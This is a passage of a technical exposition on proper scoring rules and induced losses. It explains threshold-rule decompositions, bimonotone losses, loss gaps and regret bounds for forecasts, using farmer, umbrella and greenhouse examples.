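An induced loss is strictly proper if each probability has a single best action and no two probabilities have the same one. Cubed error meets both conditions, but the farmer's loss fails the second because a forecaster who believes 5% loses nothing by saying 25%. McCarthy's idea of selling the business to the weatherman works because the weatherman then bears the induced loss, but a weatherman who owned only this farm would have no reason to distinguish 5% from 25%. Adding a small squared loss would give him a reason, because the sum of a proper loss and a strictly proper loss is strictly proper.

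The user's total loss is the sum of the induced losses over all days. The best fixed action in hindsight is k(β), where β is the base rate, so the user's regret against that action equals the forecasts' regret against the base rate under the induced loss. Kleinberg and colleagues use this equality to show that if a sequence of forecasts has low regret for every bounded proper loss, then every user with bounded losses has low regret, even when the users are unknown.

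### From a proper loss back to a user

In a formal sense, every proper loss is induced by some user's decision problem. *Persuasive Privacy* (2026) proves this by taking the possible forecasts themselves as the actions. If the loss is proper, k(p) = p is a best response, and the induced loss is the original loss. The paper calls the proof "somewhat trivial", and it doesn't describe a decision that anyone would recognise.

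Kleinberg and colleagues prove a more concrete version for proper losses whose curve L, the lowest expected loss at each probability, consists of finitely many straight pieces. Each piece corresponds to one action. Suppose L starts at 0, rises with slope 1 until p = 1/6, rises with slope 0.4 until p = 1/2, and then stays flat at 0.3. If we extend each of these three pieces to p = 0 and p = 1, its heights there are the corresponding action's losses when the outcome is 0 and 1, respectively.

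| Piece of L | Height at p = 0 (loss on a mild night) | Height at p = 1 (loss on a frosty night) | A matching action |
|---|---|---|---|
| p below 1/6 | 0 | 1 | Do nothing |
| 1/6 to 1/2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | Light heaters in the field |
| p above 1/2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Cover the crop |

Because L is concave, each extended line lies on or above it, so at any p the lowest of the three lines has height L(p). A farmer who always picks whichever of these three options has the lowest expected loss therefore has L as their curve. The only possible mismatch is at the corners, 1/6 and 1/2, where a proper loss may use some other line that touches the corner from above. Reproducing the loss there may require an extra action, such as heating only half of the field.

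The result also holds in the other direction. A user with finitely many actions always has a curve made of straight pieces, because at each probability the curve follows the lowest of finitely many lines. The curve for squared loss bends everywhere, so no user with a finite list of actions can have exactly that loss, though they can come close. Someone with squared loss who can only choose multiples of 0.1 is never more than 0.05 from the best action, which adds at most 0.0025 to the expected loss.

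### Recovering the probability from the action

For some losses the map k is reversible, and one can work out the forecast from what the user did. If the loss is smooth and the best action lies strictly between 0 and 1, the derivative of the expected loss is zero there:

(1 − p)·ℓ₀′(a) + p·ℓ₁′(a) = 0,

where ℓ₀′(a) and ℓ₁′(a) are the derivatives of ℓ(a, 0) and ℓ(a, 1) with respect to a. Solving for p gives

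p = ℓ₀′(a) / (ℓ₀′(a) − ℓ₁′(a)).

*Composite Binary Losses* (Reid and Williamson, 2009) derives this formula for machine-learning models that produce a score instead of a probability. For cubed error it becomes p = a²/(a² + (1 − a)²), so the action 1/3 corresponds to the probability 0.2.

In boosting, the action is a score s, which can be any real number. The penalty is e^(−s) if y = 1 and e^s if y = 0, and the formula gives p = 1/(1 + e^(−2s)), so a score of 1 corresponds to a probability of about 88%. Substituting the score that corresponds to p into the penalty gives √((1 − p)/p) when y = 1 and √(p/(1 − p)) when y = 0. The exponential penalty therefore induces the proper loss that Buja and colleagues identified for boosting.

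The formula fails where both derivatives are zero, and no formula can recover the forecast from the farmer's action, because every forecast from 30% upwards leads to the same action. This is a reason to publish probabilities and leave the actions to the users. *Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with an event whose chance is x₁/(x₁ + x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are two measurements between 0.1 and 1. The party host, whose threshold is 50%, should act when x₁ is at least x₂. The umbrella owner, whose threshold is 10%, should act when 9x₁ is at least x₂. Readings of (0.2, 0.8) and (0.1, 1) give chances of 20% and about 9%. A classifier built for the host outputs "no" for both, but the umbrella owner should act on the first. The probabilities work for both people, and they would also work for someone whose costs nobody had thought of when the model was trained. The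 paper's example is medical treatments that do not exist yet.

### Ties and missing minimisers

When several actions are equally good, Dawid and Musio pick one of them. The proof that the induced loss is proper works for any choice, as long as the user fixes it in advance for each value of p. For a farmer who hears a forecast of exactly 30%, covering the crop and leaving it uncovered both have an expected loss of 0.3. The choice makes no difference on average if the forecast is right, but it can matter a lot if the forecast is wrong. Over ten nights with a 30% forecast and five frosts, covering every time loses 3 and never covering loses 5.

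A best action may also fail to exist. One always exists if the list of actions is finite, or if the loss is continuous in a on the interval from 0 to 1. Brehmer and Gneiting prove a more general condition that allows jumps, as long as the loss takes the lower value at the jump. For an example where this condition fails, suppose a museum admits anyone who pays something. Paying a positive amount a has a loss of a, but paying nothing and being turned away has a loss of 1. No payment is best, because a smaller positive payment is always better than a larger one, but paying nothing is worse than paying a little. If there were a smallest coin, the list of actions would be finite and a best payment would exist.

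Brehmer and Gneiting give a more realistic example, the forecast of a quantity such as temperature. The forecaster states an expected value and a variance, which describes the uncertainty, and the penalty is the squared error divided by the stated variance. A larger stated variance always lowers the expected penalty, so no variance is best. If the variance has an upper limit, the forecaster does best to state that limit, and the induced score is a constant multiple of the squared error.

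When no action minimizes the expected loss, the user can choose one whose expected loss is within some small ε of the infimum. By the same proof, a dishonest forecast can then lower the expected induced loss by at most ε.

### Acting as if the forecast were true

The definition of k does not refer to the forecaster's record. A user who follows the map acts as if the stated probability were correct. Garg, Jung and colleagues (2023) note in *Oracle Efficient Online Multicalibration and Omniprediction* that if every forecast equals the true probability, each user minimises their expected loss every day, and no comparator can have a lower expected total, whatever the loss.

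When the forecast is wrong, k gives the best action for the wrong probability. Suppose the true chance of frost is 40% and the forecast is 20%. The farmer leaves the crop uncovered and has an expected loss of 0.4, compared with 0.3 for covering it. A forecast of 90% would have been much further from the truth, but it would have caused no extra loss, because the farmer would have covered the crop, which is the best action at 40%.

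Recalibration corrects forecasts using a record of past outcomes. People sometimes call it post-processing too, so it can be confused with k. Platt calibration, for example, fits an S-shaped curve to past forecasts and outcomes, and isotonic regression fits a rising step function. Both learn from data how to turn one probability into a better one, which is the same for every user. The map k, by contrast, turns a probability into an action, depends on the user's loss, and requires no data.

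Recalibration and k can be used together, with recalibration first. If frost followed 40% of the farmer's 20% forecasts, recalibration changes the next 20% to 40%, and k then maps 40% to covering the crop. If the price of covering later rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the farmer has to change only k. The corrected forecast is still 40%, but the farmer now leaves the crop uncovered.

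## Can every proper loss be built from simple yes-or-no bets?

A farmer who covers a crop when the forecast chance of frost reaches 30% is making one yes-or-no decision, so the loss changes only when the forecast crosses 30%. Squared loss changes with every change in the forecast, but it is an average of the losses of many such farmers, each with a different threshold. Every other bounded proper loss is a weighted sum of such losses.

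### Threshold rules

The threshold rule λ_v, for a threshold v between 0 and 1, has these losses:

| Forecast | y = 0 | y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| p below v | 0 | 1 − v |
| p at least v | v | 0 |

One can read the rule λ_v as a bet. A ticket costs v and pays 1 if the event happens, so someone who trusts the forecast p buys it when p is at least v. Buying a losing ticket loses v, and turning down a winning one forgoes a profit of 1 − v. The rule therefore measures how much less this person makes than someone who knew the outcome in advance.

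The umbrella owner's loss is exactly λ_0.1, and the party host's is λ_0.5. The farmer's induced loss has one extra term:

ℓ(k(p), y) = λ_0.3(p, y) + 0.3·y.

The term 0.3·y is the cost that the farmer can't avoid on a frosty night, whatever the forecast.

Almost any choice between two options reduces to a threshold rule in this way. The exception is a choice where one option is at least as good whatever happens, so the forecast doesn't matter. *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein, 2017) gives an example in which Alice loses 1 on a wet day and 2 on a dry day if she carries an umbrella, and 4 on a wet day and 0 on a dry day if she doesn't. Subtracting the 1 she loses on a wet day either way leaves 2 for carrying the umbrella needlessly and 3 for getting wet. Dividing both by their sum, 5, gives 0.4 and 0.6, so her loss is 5·λ_0.4 + y, where 5 is the size of the stakes and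 y adds back the 1 for wet days.

Many papers use a different form, (v − y)·sign(p − v), where the sign is 1 if p is above v and −1 if it is below. This equals 2λ_v(p, y) minus a term that depends only on the outcome (v if y = 0, and 1 − v if y = 1). The two forms therefore favour the same forecasts, but regrets are twice as large under the second. Its lowest expected loss at probability p is −|p − v|, an upside-down V with its tip at v, which is why such losses are known as V-shaped. (The V is the right way up in papers that count rewards.)

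For λ_v, the curve L of lowest expected losses is tent-shaped. It rises from 0 with slope 1 − v to a height of v(1 − v) at p = v, then falls back to 0 with slope −v. Its only bend is at v, where the slope drops by 1.

### Slicing the curve

Any concave curve can be cut into tents like these and a straight line. For the farmer who can also light heaters, the slope of the curve L drops by 0.6 at p = 1/6 (from 1 to 0.4) and by 0.4 at p = 1/2 (from 0.4 to 0). Subtracting 0.6 times the tent at 1/6 and 0.4 times the tent at 1/2 removes both bends and leaves a straight line. Tents have height 0 at p = 0 and p = 1, so the line has the same endpoints as L, running from L(0) = 0 to L(1) = 0.3.

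The losses are the heights of L's tangents at p = 0 and p = 1, and the tangents to a sum of curves are the sums of their tangents. The farmer's loss is therefore

0.3·y + 0.6·λ_{1/6}(p, y) + 0.4·λ_{1/2}(p, y).

Adding up the three terms, in that order, recovers the losses of the three actions.

| Forecast | Mild night | Frosty night |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/6 (do nothing) | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 | 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1 |
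| 1/6 to 1/2 (light heaters) | 0 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.1 | 0.3 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.5 |
| 1/2 or more (cover) | 0 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.3 + 0 + 0 = 0.3 |

So a farmer with three options has the same losses as someone making two bets, one on whether to do anything and one on whether to switch from heaters to covers.

The same steps work for any proper loss whose curve has finitely many straight pieces. The weight on each threshold is the drop in slope there, which can't be negative because L is concave.

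If the curve bends smoothly, the sum becomes an integral. Define the weight w(v) = −L″(v), the rate at which the slope is falling at v. For a proper loss, ℓ(p, 0) = L(p) − p·L′(p), and the derivative of the right-hand side is −p·L″(p), or p·w(p). Similarly, the derivative of ℓ(p, 1) is −(1 − p)·w(p). Integrating gives

ℓ(p, 0) = L(0) + ∫ v·w(v) dv, over v from 0 to p

ℓ(p, 1) = L(1) + ∫ (1 − v)·w(v) dv, over v from p to 1.

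On a dry day, λ_v costs v for every threshold up to p, and on a wet day it costs 1 − v for every threshold above p. The two integrals are therefore the total threshold losses, weighted by w, and

ℓ(p, y) = c(y) + ∫ λ_v(p, y)·w(v) dv, over v from 0 to 1,

where c(0) = L(0) and c(1) = L(1). For a curve with both corners and smooth bends, the weight of any range of thresholds is the total drop in slope across it. Conversely, every such mixture is proper, because an honest forecast minimises the expected value of each λ_v and so also of their weighted sum.

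Shuford, Albert and Massengill proved a version for smooth losses in 1966. In *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (1989), Schervish proved a much more general version while looking for a way to compare forecasters on a finite record. Buja and colleagues gave a short proof for a slightly smaller class of losses and interpreted v and 1 − v as the costs of a false positive and a false negative. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) loosely compares the result to the Fourier transform, which represents a signal as a sum of simple waves.

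### Forecasts that fall exactly on a threshold

When v has a weight of its own, a proper loss can use any of several lines at the corner at v to score a forecast equal to v. The rule λ_v uses the line of someone who acts on a tie, and a variant, λ⁻_v, uses the line of someone who doesn't. Every other permissible line is a weighted average of these two, so the exact statement of the theorem splits the weight at v between λ_v and λ⁻_v.

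Papers differ on how to treat a forecast of exactly v. Buja and colleagues count it as below the threshold, while Kleinberg and colleagues and *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (2026) set the V-shaped loss to 0 there, which amounts to counting it half as below and half as above. The choice can change the total loss on a record, as in the farmer's ten nights with a forecast of exactly 30%. It makes no difference for squared loss, because no single threshold has any weight.

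Similarly, a proper loss may add a penalty for saying 100% and being wrong, since someone who honestly says 100% never expects to incur it. The rule λ_1 is such a penalty, and λ⁻_0 is the matching penalty for a wrong 0%.

A bound that holds for the ordinary threshold rules at every threshold also holds for λ⁻_v, which treats ties differently. With finitely many different forecasts, raising the threshold slightly above v puts the forecast v below it and leaves every other forecast on the same side. The total under λ⁻_v is therefore the limit of totals under the ordinary rules as the threshold falls to v. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* also proves that either tie rule alone is enough when searching for the loss that relabelling the forecasts can reduce most.

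### The weights behind familiar losses

For squared loss, L(p) = p(1 − p), so the weight is 2 at every threshold. The dry-day loss is ∫ 2v dv from 0 to p, or p², and the wet-day loss is ∫ 2(1 − v) dv from p to 1, or (1 − p)². Buja and colleagues list the weight as 1, which gives half of squared loss. For log loss, the weight is 1/(v(1 − v)). The dry-day loss is ∫ 1/(1 − v) dv from 0 to p, or −ln(1 − p), and the wet-day loss is ∫ 1/v dv from p to 1, or −ln p. Log loss is unbounded and its total weight is infinite, but the representation still holds.

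The 0–1 loss is 2·λ_{1/2}, so all its weight is at 1/2. The table compares the weights of the other losses at three thresholds. It includes the spherical score, another strictly proper loss, which Levinstein discusses.

| Loss | Weight w(v) | At 1% | At 10% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Log | 1/(v(1 − v)) | 101 | 11 | 4 |
| Boosting | 1/(2·(v(1 − v))^(3/2)) | 508 | 19 | 4 |
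| Spherical | 1/(2v² − 2v + 1)^(3/2) | 1.03 | 1.35 | 2.83 |

Levinstein interprets the weight at v as someone's probability density for facing a bet with threshold v, multiplied by the stakes they expect. For example, squared loss matches the expected loss from being offered a ticket that pays $2 if it rains, at a price drawn uniformly at random between $0 and $2. Someone with a 30% forecast buys the ticket if it costs $0.60 or less. On a dry day, they have a 30% chance of having bought it, at an average price of $0.30, so their expected loss is $0.09. On a wet day, they have a 70% chance of having turned it down, missing an average profit of $0.70, so their expected loss is $0.49. These are the squared losses of a 30% forecast, 0.3² and 0.7².

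Log loss gives far more weight to bets at extreme odds. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) quotes the view that, under log loss, it is "an unforgivable sin" to call an extremely improbable event impossible. Levinstein thinks log loss suits a forecast of whether one's house will burn down, but only up to a point. Chances of 1% and 0.01% call for different insurance, but chances of one in a million and one in ten million lead to the same decisions.

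The weights also help explain scores that don't look like proper losses. According to *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), David Hand rediscovered the mixtures and applied them to the AUC, a popular measure of how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones. For a calibrated classifier, the AUC corresponds to a mixture of threshold losses, but with weights that the paper calls undesirable.

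Buja and colleagues advise putting most of the bend near one threshold. One way is to use their weights w(v) = v^(α−1)·(1 − v)^(β−1), with α/(α + β) equal to that threshold. For the umbrella owner, α = 2 and β = 18 would work, and doubling both would concentrate the weight more tightly around 10%.

Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, study a case where putting all the weight on one threshold is best. They want to reward a forecaster's effort with a score between 0 and 1. Suppose the forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 40%, but could check for a front and learn that it is either 20% or 60%, with equal probability. Checking lowers the expected loss from 0.24 to 0.20 under squared loss, and from 0.24 to 0.14 under λ_0.4. The largest possible penalty under λ_0.4 is only 0.6, so the rule can be scaled up until the maximum is 1. This raises the gain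 from checking to about 0.17, roughly four times the gain under squared loss. Li and colleagues prove that the best rule is always V-shaped with its tip at the forecaster's initial estimate, so whoever sets the score needs to know only that estimate, and not what the forecaster might learn. In peer grading, the application they had in mind, knowing the average grade would be enough.

### What a wrong forecast costs

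Suppose the true probability is r and the forecast is q. Under λ_v, the forecast does no harm if q and r are on the same side of v, because the user takes the right action anyway. If they are on opposite sides, the user takes the wrong action, and the two actions' expected losses, v(1 − r) for acting and (1 − v)r for not acting, differ by |v − r|. Adding up over thresholds gives another formula for D, the extra expected loss from a misreport:

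D(q, r) = ∫ w(v)·|v − r| dv, over the thresholds v between q and r.

(At corners the integral becomes a sum.) For squared loss it gives (q − r)² again.

If the true chance of frost is 10%, a forecast of 60% lies beyond both thresholds for the farmer with heaters, and the extra expected loss is 0.6 × (1/6 − 0.1) + 0.4 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20. A direct calculation gives the same result, since the expected loss is 0.3 from covering the crop and 0.1 from doing nothing. A forecast of 40% lies beyond only the lower threshold, so the extra expected loss is 0.04.

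*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) checked the log-loss version numerically in a betting game. It measured how far each rule for combining forecasts fell short of an ideal forecaster, the oracle, both directly from the bets and by integrating the extra threshold losses. The two results agreed to four decimal places for every rule. In one setting, both were 0.0891 bits per round for a plain average of the forecasts.

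The formula also shows why moving a forecast towards the truth never increases expected loss under any proper loss, a result proved by Buja and colleagues. As q moves towards r, the range of thresholds between them shrinks and each remaining threshold contributes the same amount as before, so the extra loss can only fall or stay the same. It strictly falls if every interval of thresholds has positive weight.

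"Towards" here means closer to the true probability without passing it. If the true probability is 30%, a forecast of 35% is closer than one of 10%. But under λ_{1/3} the 35% forecast has an extra expected loss of 0.033 and the 10% forecast has none, because only 35% is on the wrong side of 1/3.

*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* applies this property to isotonic regression, which recalibrates forecasts with the rising step function that has the lowest squared loss on the record. The paper proves that the same function also minimizes the total of every other bounded proper loss, so a forecaster can recalibrate this way without knowing the users' losses.

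### From threshold rules to every bounded proper loss

Regret compares two total losses on the same days, so the term c(y) cancels. What remains is a weighted sum of regrets:

regret under ℓ = ∫ w(v)·(regret under λ_v) dv.

This explains how the forecaster in Kleinberg and colleagues' 100-day example, who was wrong on 10 wet days and 10 dry ones, could have a lower squared loss than the 50% base rate but double the umbrella owner's loss. For any threshold v strictly between 0 and 1, following the forecaster's 0% or 100% forecasts gives a total loss of 10(1 − v) + 10v = 10. Acting on the base rate gives a total loss of 50v when v is at most 1/2 and 50(1 − v) when v is higher.

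| Threshold v | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret under λ_v | 7.5 | 5 | 0 | −5 | −15 | 0 | 5 |

Squared loss gives all thresholds the same weight, and the large gains in the middle outweigh the losses at both ends. The weighted total is −5, which matches the difference between the two squared losses, 20 and 25.

A forecaster who has low regret at every threshold has no such losses to hide. The total weight is the drop in the slope of L between p = 0 and p = 1, and the slope at p equals ℓ(p, 1) − ℓ(p, 0). If the losses lie between 0 and 1, the slope lies between −1 and 1, so the total weight is at most 2. Therefore

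regret under ℓ ≤ 2 × (the largest regret under any λ_v).

Kleinberg and colleagues proved this bound in terms of V-shaped losses and call the largest regret over them the V-calibration error. This error is easy to compute because the regret is piecewise linear in v and bends or jumps only at the forecasts used and at the base rate. The bound does not cover log loss, whose total weight is infinite. In the 100-day example, the forecaster's log loss is also infinite.

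The factor of 2 is sometimes needed. Suppose a newspaper prints "wet", "dry" or "no idea" each day, with a loss of 1 for a wrong prediction, 0.01 for "no idea" and 0 for a correct prediction. The newspaper's induced loss is λ_0.01 + λ_0.99. If it follows the 100 forecasts above, it is wrong 20 times and loses 20. If it uses the base rate instead, it prints "no idea" every day and loses 1. Its regret is therefore 19, while no single threshold rule has a regret above 10.

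The argument also works if the comparator is a rival rule that states a different probability each day, since c(y) still cancels. Proofs about all bounded proper losses can therefore focus on threshold rules. But threshold rules jump at v, so they lack mixability, a property of squared and log loss that Liu and colleagues use to prove smaller regret bounds. The reduction is also specific to yes-or-no events. Kleinberg and colleagues show that no family with finitely many parameters generates all proper losses once there are four or more outcomes, and Hu, Tian and Yang (2026), in *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction*, note that the natural extension already fails with three outcomes.

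## What does it mean for a loss to be bimonotone, and how does that relate to being proper?

Absolute error is not proper, but it is a reasonable way to penalise someone. The action 0.9 has a lower loss than 0.6 on a wet day and a higher loss on a dry day. Many people who act on forecasts have losses like this, which favour actions closer to the outcome without rewarding an honest probability.

A loss is bimonotone if ℓ(a, 0) never falls and ℓ(a, 1) never rises as a goes from 0 to 1. Of any two actions, the one closer to the outcome never has the higher loss. The umbrella owner's loss is bimonotone because carrying the umbrella gives a higher loss on a dry day and a lower loss on a wet one. So is the loss of the farmer who covers a share a of the field, which is 0.3a on a mild night and 1 − 0.7a on a frosty one. The definition allows the loss to stay constant over a range of actions, so every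 threshold rule is bimonotone too.

The definition only compares actions under the same outcome, so one can check it separately on each outcome's penalty curve. The relative size of the wet-day and dry-day penalties doesn't matter, and neither does the probability of rain. Each curve has its highest and lowest points at a = 0 and a = 1, so a bimonotone loss is bounded whenever the four penalties at those endpoints are finite.

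Garg and colleagues use bimonotone losses to extend a regret guarantee beyond proper losses, but their 2023 preprint reverses the directions given here. It has the loss rising with the action when y = 1 and falling when y = 0. Read literally, that excludes squared error and admits the perverse loss 1 − |a − y|. The printed directions would suit a reward. The proof needs the directions given here, because it starts from the claim that action 0 is optimal for someone certain that y = 0. Under the printed directions, that person's best action would be 1.

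### Every proper loss is bimonotone

Take a proper loss and two forecasts p and q, with p below q. Let A be the extra penalty on a dry day for stating q instead of p, and let B be the saving on a wet day:

A = ℓ(q, 0) − ℓ(p, 0)

B = ℓ(p, 1) − ℓ(q, 1).

We need to show that neither A nor B can be negative. Someone who believes p does at least as well by stating p as by stating q, so the expected saving from stating q is no larger than the expected extra penalty:

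p·B ≤ (1 − p)·A.

Someone who believes q does at least as well by stating q, so for that person the comparison goes the other way:

(1 − q)·A ≤ q·B.

Multiplying the first inequality by q and the second by p puts the same quantity, pq·B, in both. Chaining them together gives

p(1 − q)·A ≤ pq·B ≤ q(1 − p)·A.

The difference between the two ends is (q − p)·A, which therefore can't be negative. Since q is larger than p, A can't be negative either. To deal with B, multiply the first inequality by 1 − q and the second by 1 − p. This gives

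p(1 − q)·B ≤ (1 − p)(1 − q)·A ≤ q(1 − p)·B,

and B can't be negative for the same reason.

In words, suppose that stating the higher probability, q, gave a smaller loss on dry days than stating p. To keep the person who believes p honest, stating q would have to give a larger loss on wet days. But then stating q would appeal most to people who think rain unlikely, and the person who believes q would do better by stating p, so the loss would not be proper.

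The proof uses no derivatives, so it covers losses with jumps. It assumes finite penalties, but it extends to log loss because the infinite penalties occur only at the worst possible forecasts, a = 0 on a wet day and a = 1 on a dry one.

### What being proper adds

When B is positive, the two inequalities in the proof are equivalent to

p/(1 − p) ≤ A/B ≤ q/(1 − q).

The outer terms are the odds of rain under the two beliefs. A bimonotone loss only has to make A and B non-negative, while a proper loss also has to keep A/B within these limits. For squared loss with p = 0.2 and q = 0.6, A is 0.32 and B is 0.48, so A/B is 0.67, which is between the limits of 0.25 and 1.5.

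Absolute error is bimonotone but not proper. If a is the forecast probability of rain, the loss is a on a dry day, which rises with a, and 1 − a on a wet day, which falls. Raising the forecast from p to q increases the dry-day loss by as much as it reduces the wet-day loss, so the ratio of the increase to the reduction is always 1. For p = 0.6 and q = 0.8, a proper loss needs a ratio between 1.5 and 4. Because the ratio is too low, someone who believes the probability is 0.6 has a lower expected loss if they state 0.8.

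Cubed error is also bimonotone, since the loss when the event doesn't happen, a³, rises with the prediction a, and the loss when it does happen, (1 − a)³, falls. But it isn't proper. Moving the prediction from p = 0.2 to q = 1/3 raises the first loss by A ≈ 0.029 and lowers the second by B ≈ 0.216. The ratio A/B is about 0.13, below the lower limit of p/(1 − p) = 0.25 for a proper loss, so someone who believes the probability is 0.2 has a lower expected loss if they state 1/3.

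As p and q both approach a, the two limits approach a/(1 − a). Apart from the sign, this is the ratio between the two slopes of a smooth proper loss, which are a·w(a) on a dry day and −(1 − a)·w(a) on a wet one. A differentiable loss is proper exactly when its slopes have this form for some nonnegative weight w, a result Reid and Williamson trace to Shuford and his co-authors.

Either curve therefore determines the other, up to a constant. Suppose we want a proper loss with the dry-day penalty a³. Its slope is 3a², so w(a) = 3a, and the wet-day curve must have slope −3a(1 − a). If the penalty is to be 0 at a = 1, the only possibility is

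ℓ(a, 1) = 1/2 − 3a²/2 + a³.

Suppose a prediction a between 0 and 1 has loss a³ when the outcome is 0 and a³ − 3a²/2 + 1/2 when the outcome is 1. If you believe the probability of 1 is p, the derivative of your expected loss is 3a(a − p), so predicting p minimizes it. Bimonotonicity would allow a³ to be paired with any loss for outcome 1 that never rises as a increases, including the (1 − a)³ of cubed error.

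### Changing the labels

A grower heats a greenhouse with a dial that runs from 0 to 1. On a mild night (y = 0) the best setting is 0. On a frosty night (y = 1) the best setting is 0.7, because anything higher wastes fuel. Let the losses be

ℓ(a, 0) = a² and ℓ(a, 1) = (a − 0.7)².

Turning the dial from 0.7 to 1 raises the frosty-night loss from 0 to 0.09, so the loss is not bimonotone. If frost has probability p, the derivative of the expected loss at setting a is 2(a − 0.7p), so the best setting is k(p) = 0.7p.

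| Forecast p | Dial setting k(p) | Loss on a mild night | Loss on a frosty night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.1225 | 0.1225 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0 |

In terms of the forecast p, the losses are 0.49p² and 0.49(1 − p)². This is squared loss multiplied by 0.49, which is both proper and bimonotone. The greenhouse is the same as before, but each setting is now labeled with the forecast for which it is the best choice. Settings above 0.7 no longer appear, because 0.7 is better on both kinds of night.

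The same repair works for any loss that has a best action for every probability, because the induced loss is always proper and proper losses are bimonotone. Whether a loss is bimonotone therefore depends on both the problem and how its actions are numbered.

For a finite list of options, we can find a good numbering without k. We first cross out every option that another option matches or beats on both kinds of night, keeping one of any that are identical. We then sort the rest by their loss on a mild night, from lowest to highest. Their frosty-night losses must fall from each option to the next, since we would already have crossed out any option that had a higher loss than another on a mild night and no lower loss on a frosty one.

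This method can keep options that k never uses. Suppose light heaters in the field cost the farmer 0.2 on a mild night and 0.6 on a frosty one, which is 0.1 more than in the earlier example. Going from doing nothing to heaters to covers, the losses rise from 0 to 0.2 to 0.3 on a mild night and fall from 1 to 0.6 to 0.3 on a frosty one, so the order is bimonotone. But the heaters are never the best choice. They come closest at a 30% forecast, where their expected loss is 0.32, compared with 0.3 for both doing nothing and covering. A bimonotone loss can include options like this, but a proper loss cannot, because every action a is a best response to the forecast p = a.

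### The endpoint property

Under a bimonotone loss, the action k(0) never has a higher loss than the action 0, and k(1) never has a higher loss than the action 1, whichever outcome occurs and however the user breaks ties.

We first prove it for k(0). Someone who hears a forecast of 0 picks an action with the lowest loss for y = 0, so if y is 0, the loss from k(0) is no greater than the loss from the action 0. If y is 1, k(0) is at least as close to the outcome as the action 0 is, so its loss is again no greater. The proof for k(1) is the same with the outcomes exchanged. A best action always exists for these two forecasts, since 0 minimises ℓ(a, 0) and 1 minimises ℓ(a, 1).

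The preprint by Garg and colleagues states the property as an equality, which is slightly too strong. Suppose the farmer has enough old sheets to cover a fifth of the field for free. With a forecast of 0, covering any share up to 0.2 is a best action. If the farmer covers 0.2 and frost comes, the loss is 0.8, compared with 1 for covering nothing. The inequality is enough for their proof, because the actions 0 and 1 are those of a comparator, and a comparator with a higher loss is easier to match.

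The property doesn't extend to actions between 0 and 1. Under absolute error, a user given a forecast of 0.6 takes the action 1, which has a loss of 1 on a dry day, while the action 0.6 would have had a loss of 0.6. The property therefore suits comparators that output only 0 or 1, the kind used in the regret theorem of Garg and his co-authors.

If a loss is not bimonotone, even a forecast of 0 or 1 can lead to an action that does worse than using the forecast itself as the action. Under the perverse loss 1 − |a − y|, a forecast of 0 leads to the action 1, which has a loss of 1 if it rains, while the action 0 would have had a loss of 0. Some losses that are not bimonotone avoid this problem. On the greenhouse dial, for example, k(1) is 0.7, which is better than 1 on either kind of night.

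### The loss gap

The loss gap Δ(a) = ℓ(a, 1) − ℓ(a, 0) measures how much the outcome matters to someone who has taken action a. For the umbrella owner, the gap is 0.9 without the umbrella and −0.1 with it. The farmer who covers the whole crop loses 0.3 either way, so the gap is 0.

As a goes from 0 to 1, a bimonotone loss has ℓ(a, 1) never rising and ℓ(a, 0) never falling, so the gap ℓ(a, 1) − ℓ(a, 0) never rises. Kleinberg and colleagues note that for a smooth proper loss, this gap is the slope of the concave curve L.

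A higher forecast therefore never requires a lower action. If the forecast rises and the user lowers the action, the gap can't rise, because the induced loss is proper, and it can't fall, because the user's own loss is bimonotone. The gap must stay the same, and under a bimonotone loss this is possible only if both actions have the same loss on dry days and the same loss on wet days, so the user had no need to lower the action.

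Squared error and absolute error have the same gap, 1 − 2a. They differ by a(1 − a), and the difference is the same whether or not it rains:

|a − y| = (a − y)² + a(1 − a).

So absolute error is squared error plus a penalty for hedging, which is zero at a = 0 and a = 1 and largest at a = 1/2. Because of this penalty, a forecaster can lower their expected loss by exaggerating.

Any loss whose gap never increases can be split into a proper loss and a term that depends on the action but not on the outcome. The gap is the slope of a concave curve, and the tangents to that curve define a proper loss with the same gap. Because the gaps match, the original loss and the proper loss differ by the same amount for either outcome. If this amount varies with the action, the original loss is not proper.

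The greenhouse loss has the gap 0.49 − 1.4a, which never increases, and it splits into

0.7·(a − y)² − 0.21·y + 0.3a².

The last term acts like a fuel bill that the grower pays in any weather. Above 0.7, turning up the dial adds more to the fuel bill than it saves in frost damage, so the loss on a frosty night rises. A loss can therefore have a gap that never increases and still not be bimonotone.

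### Lipschitz, convex and bounded-variation losses

Theorems about many users at once often assume other properties of the loss. A loss is Lipschitz if, for some constant c, changing the action by any amount d changes the loss by at most c times d. It is convex if, for each outcome, the straight line joining any two points on the curve of loss against action never goes below the curve.

The variation of a function is the total amount it rises and falls as a goes from 0 to 1. Okoroafor and colleagues define bounded-variation losses by limiting the variation of the gap Δ. Every bounded bimonotone loss has bounded variation, because its gap never rises and so has variation Δ(0) − Δ(1). This difference is the extra loss from being completely wrong instead of completely right on a wet day, plus the same extra loss on a dry day. It is 1 for the umbrella owner, 2 for squared loss, and at most 2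 for any bimonotone loss with values between 0 and 1.

Okoroafor and colleagues allow losses between −1 and 1 and limit the variation of the gap to 2. They say that every proper loss in this range qualifies, but the limit would need to be 4 for that to be true. For example, a loss of 1 for a forecast on the wrong side of 50% and −1 for one on the right side is proper, and its gap falls from 2 to −2. Halving the loss brings it within the limit, so the error affects only constants in their bounds.

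Bounded convex losses and Lipschitz losses also have bounded variation. Neither class contains all bimonotone losses, and each includes some losses that are not bimonotone. The table gives an example of each combination, and every loss in it has bounded variation.

| Loss | Proper | Bimonotone | Lipschitz | Convex |
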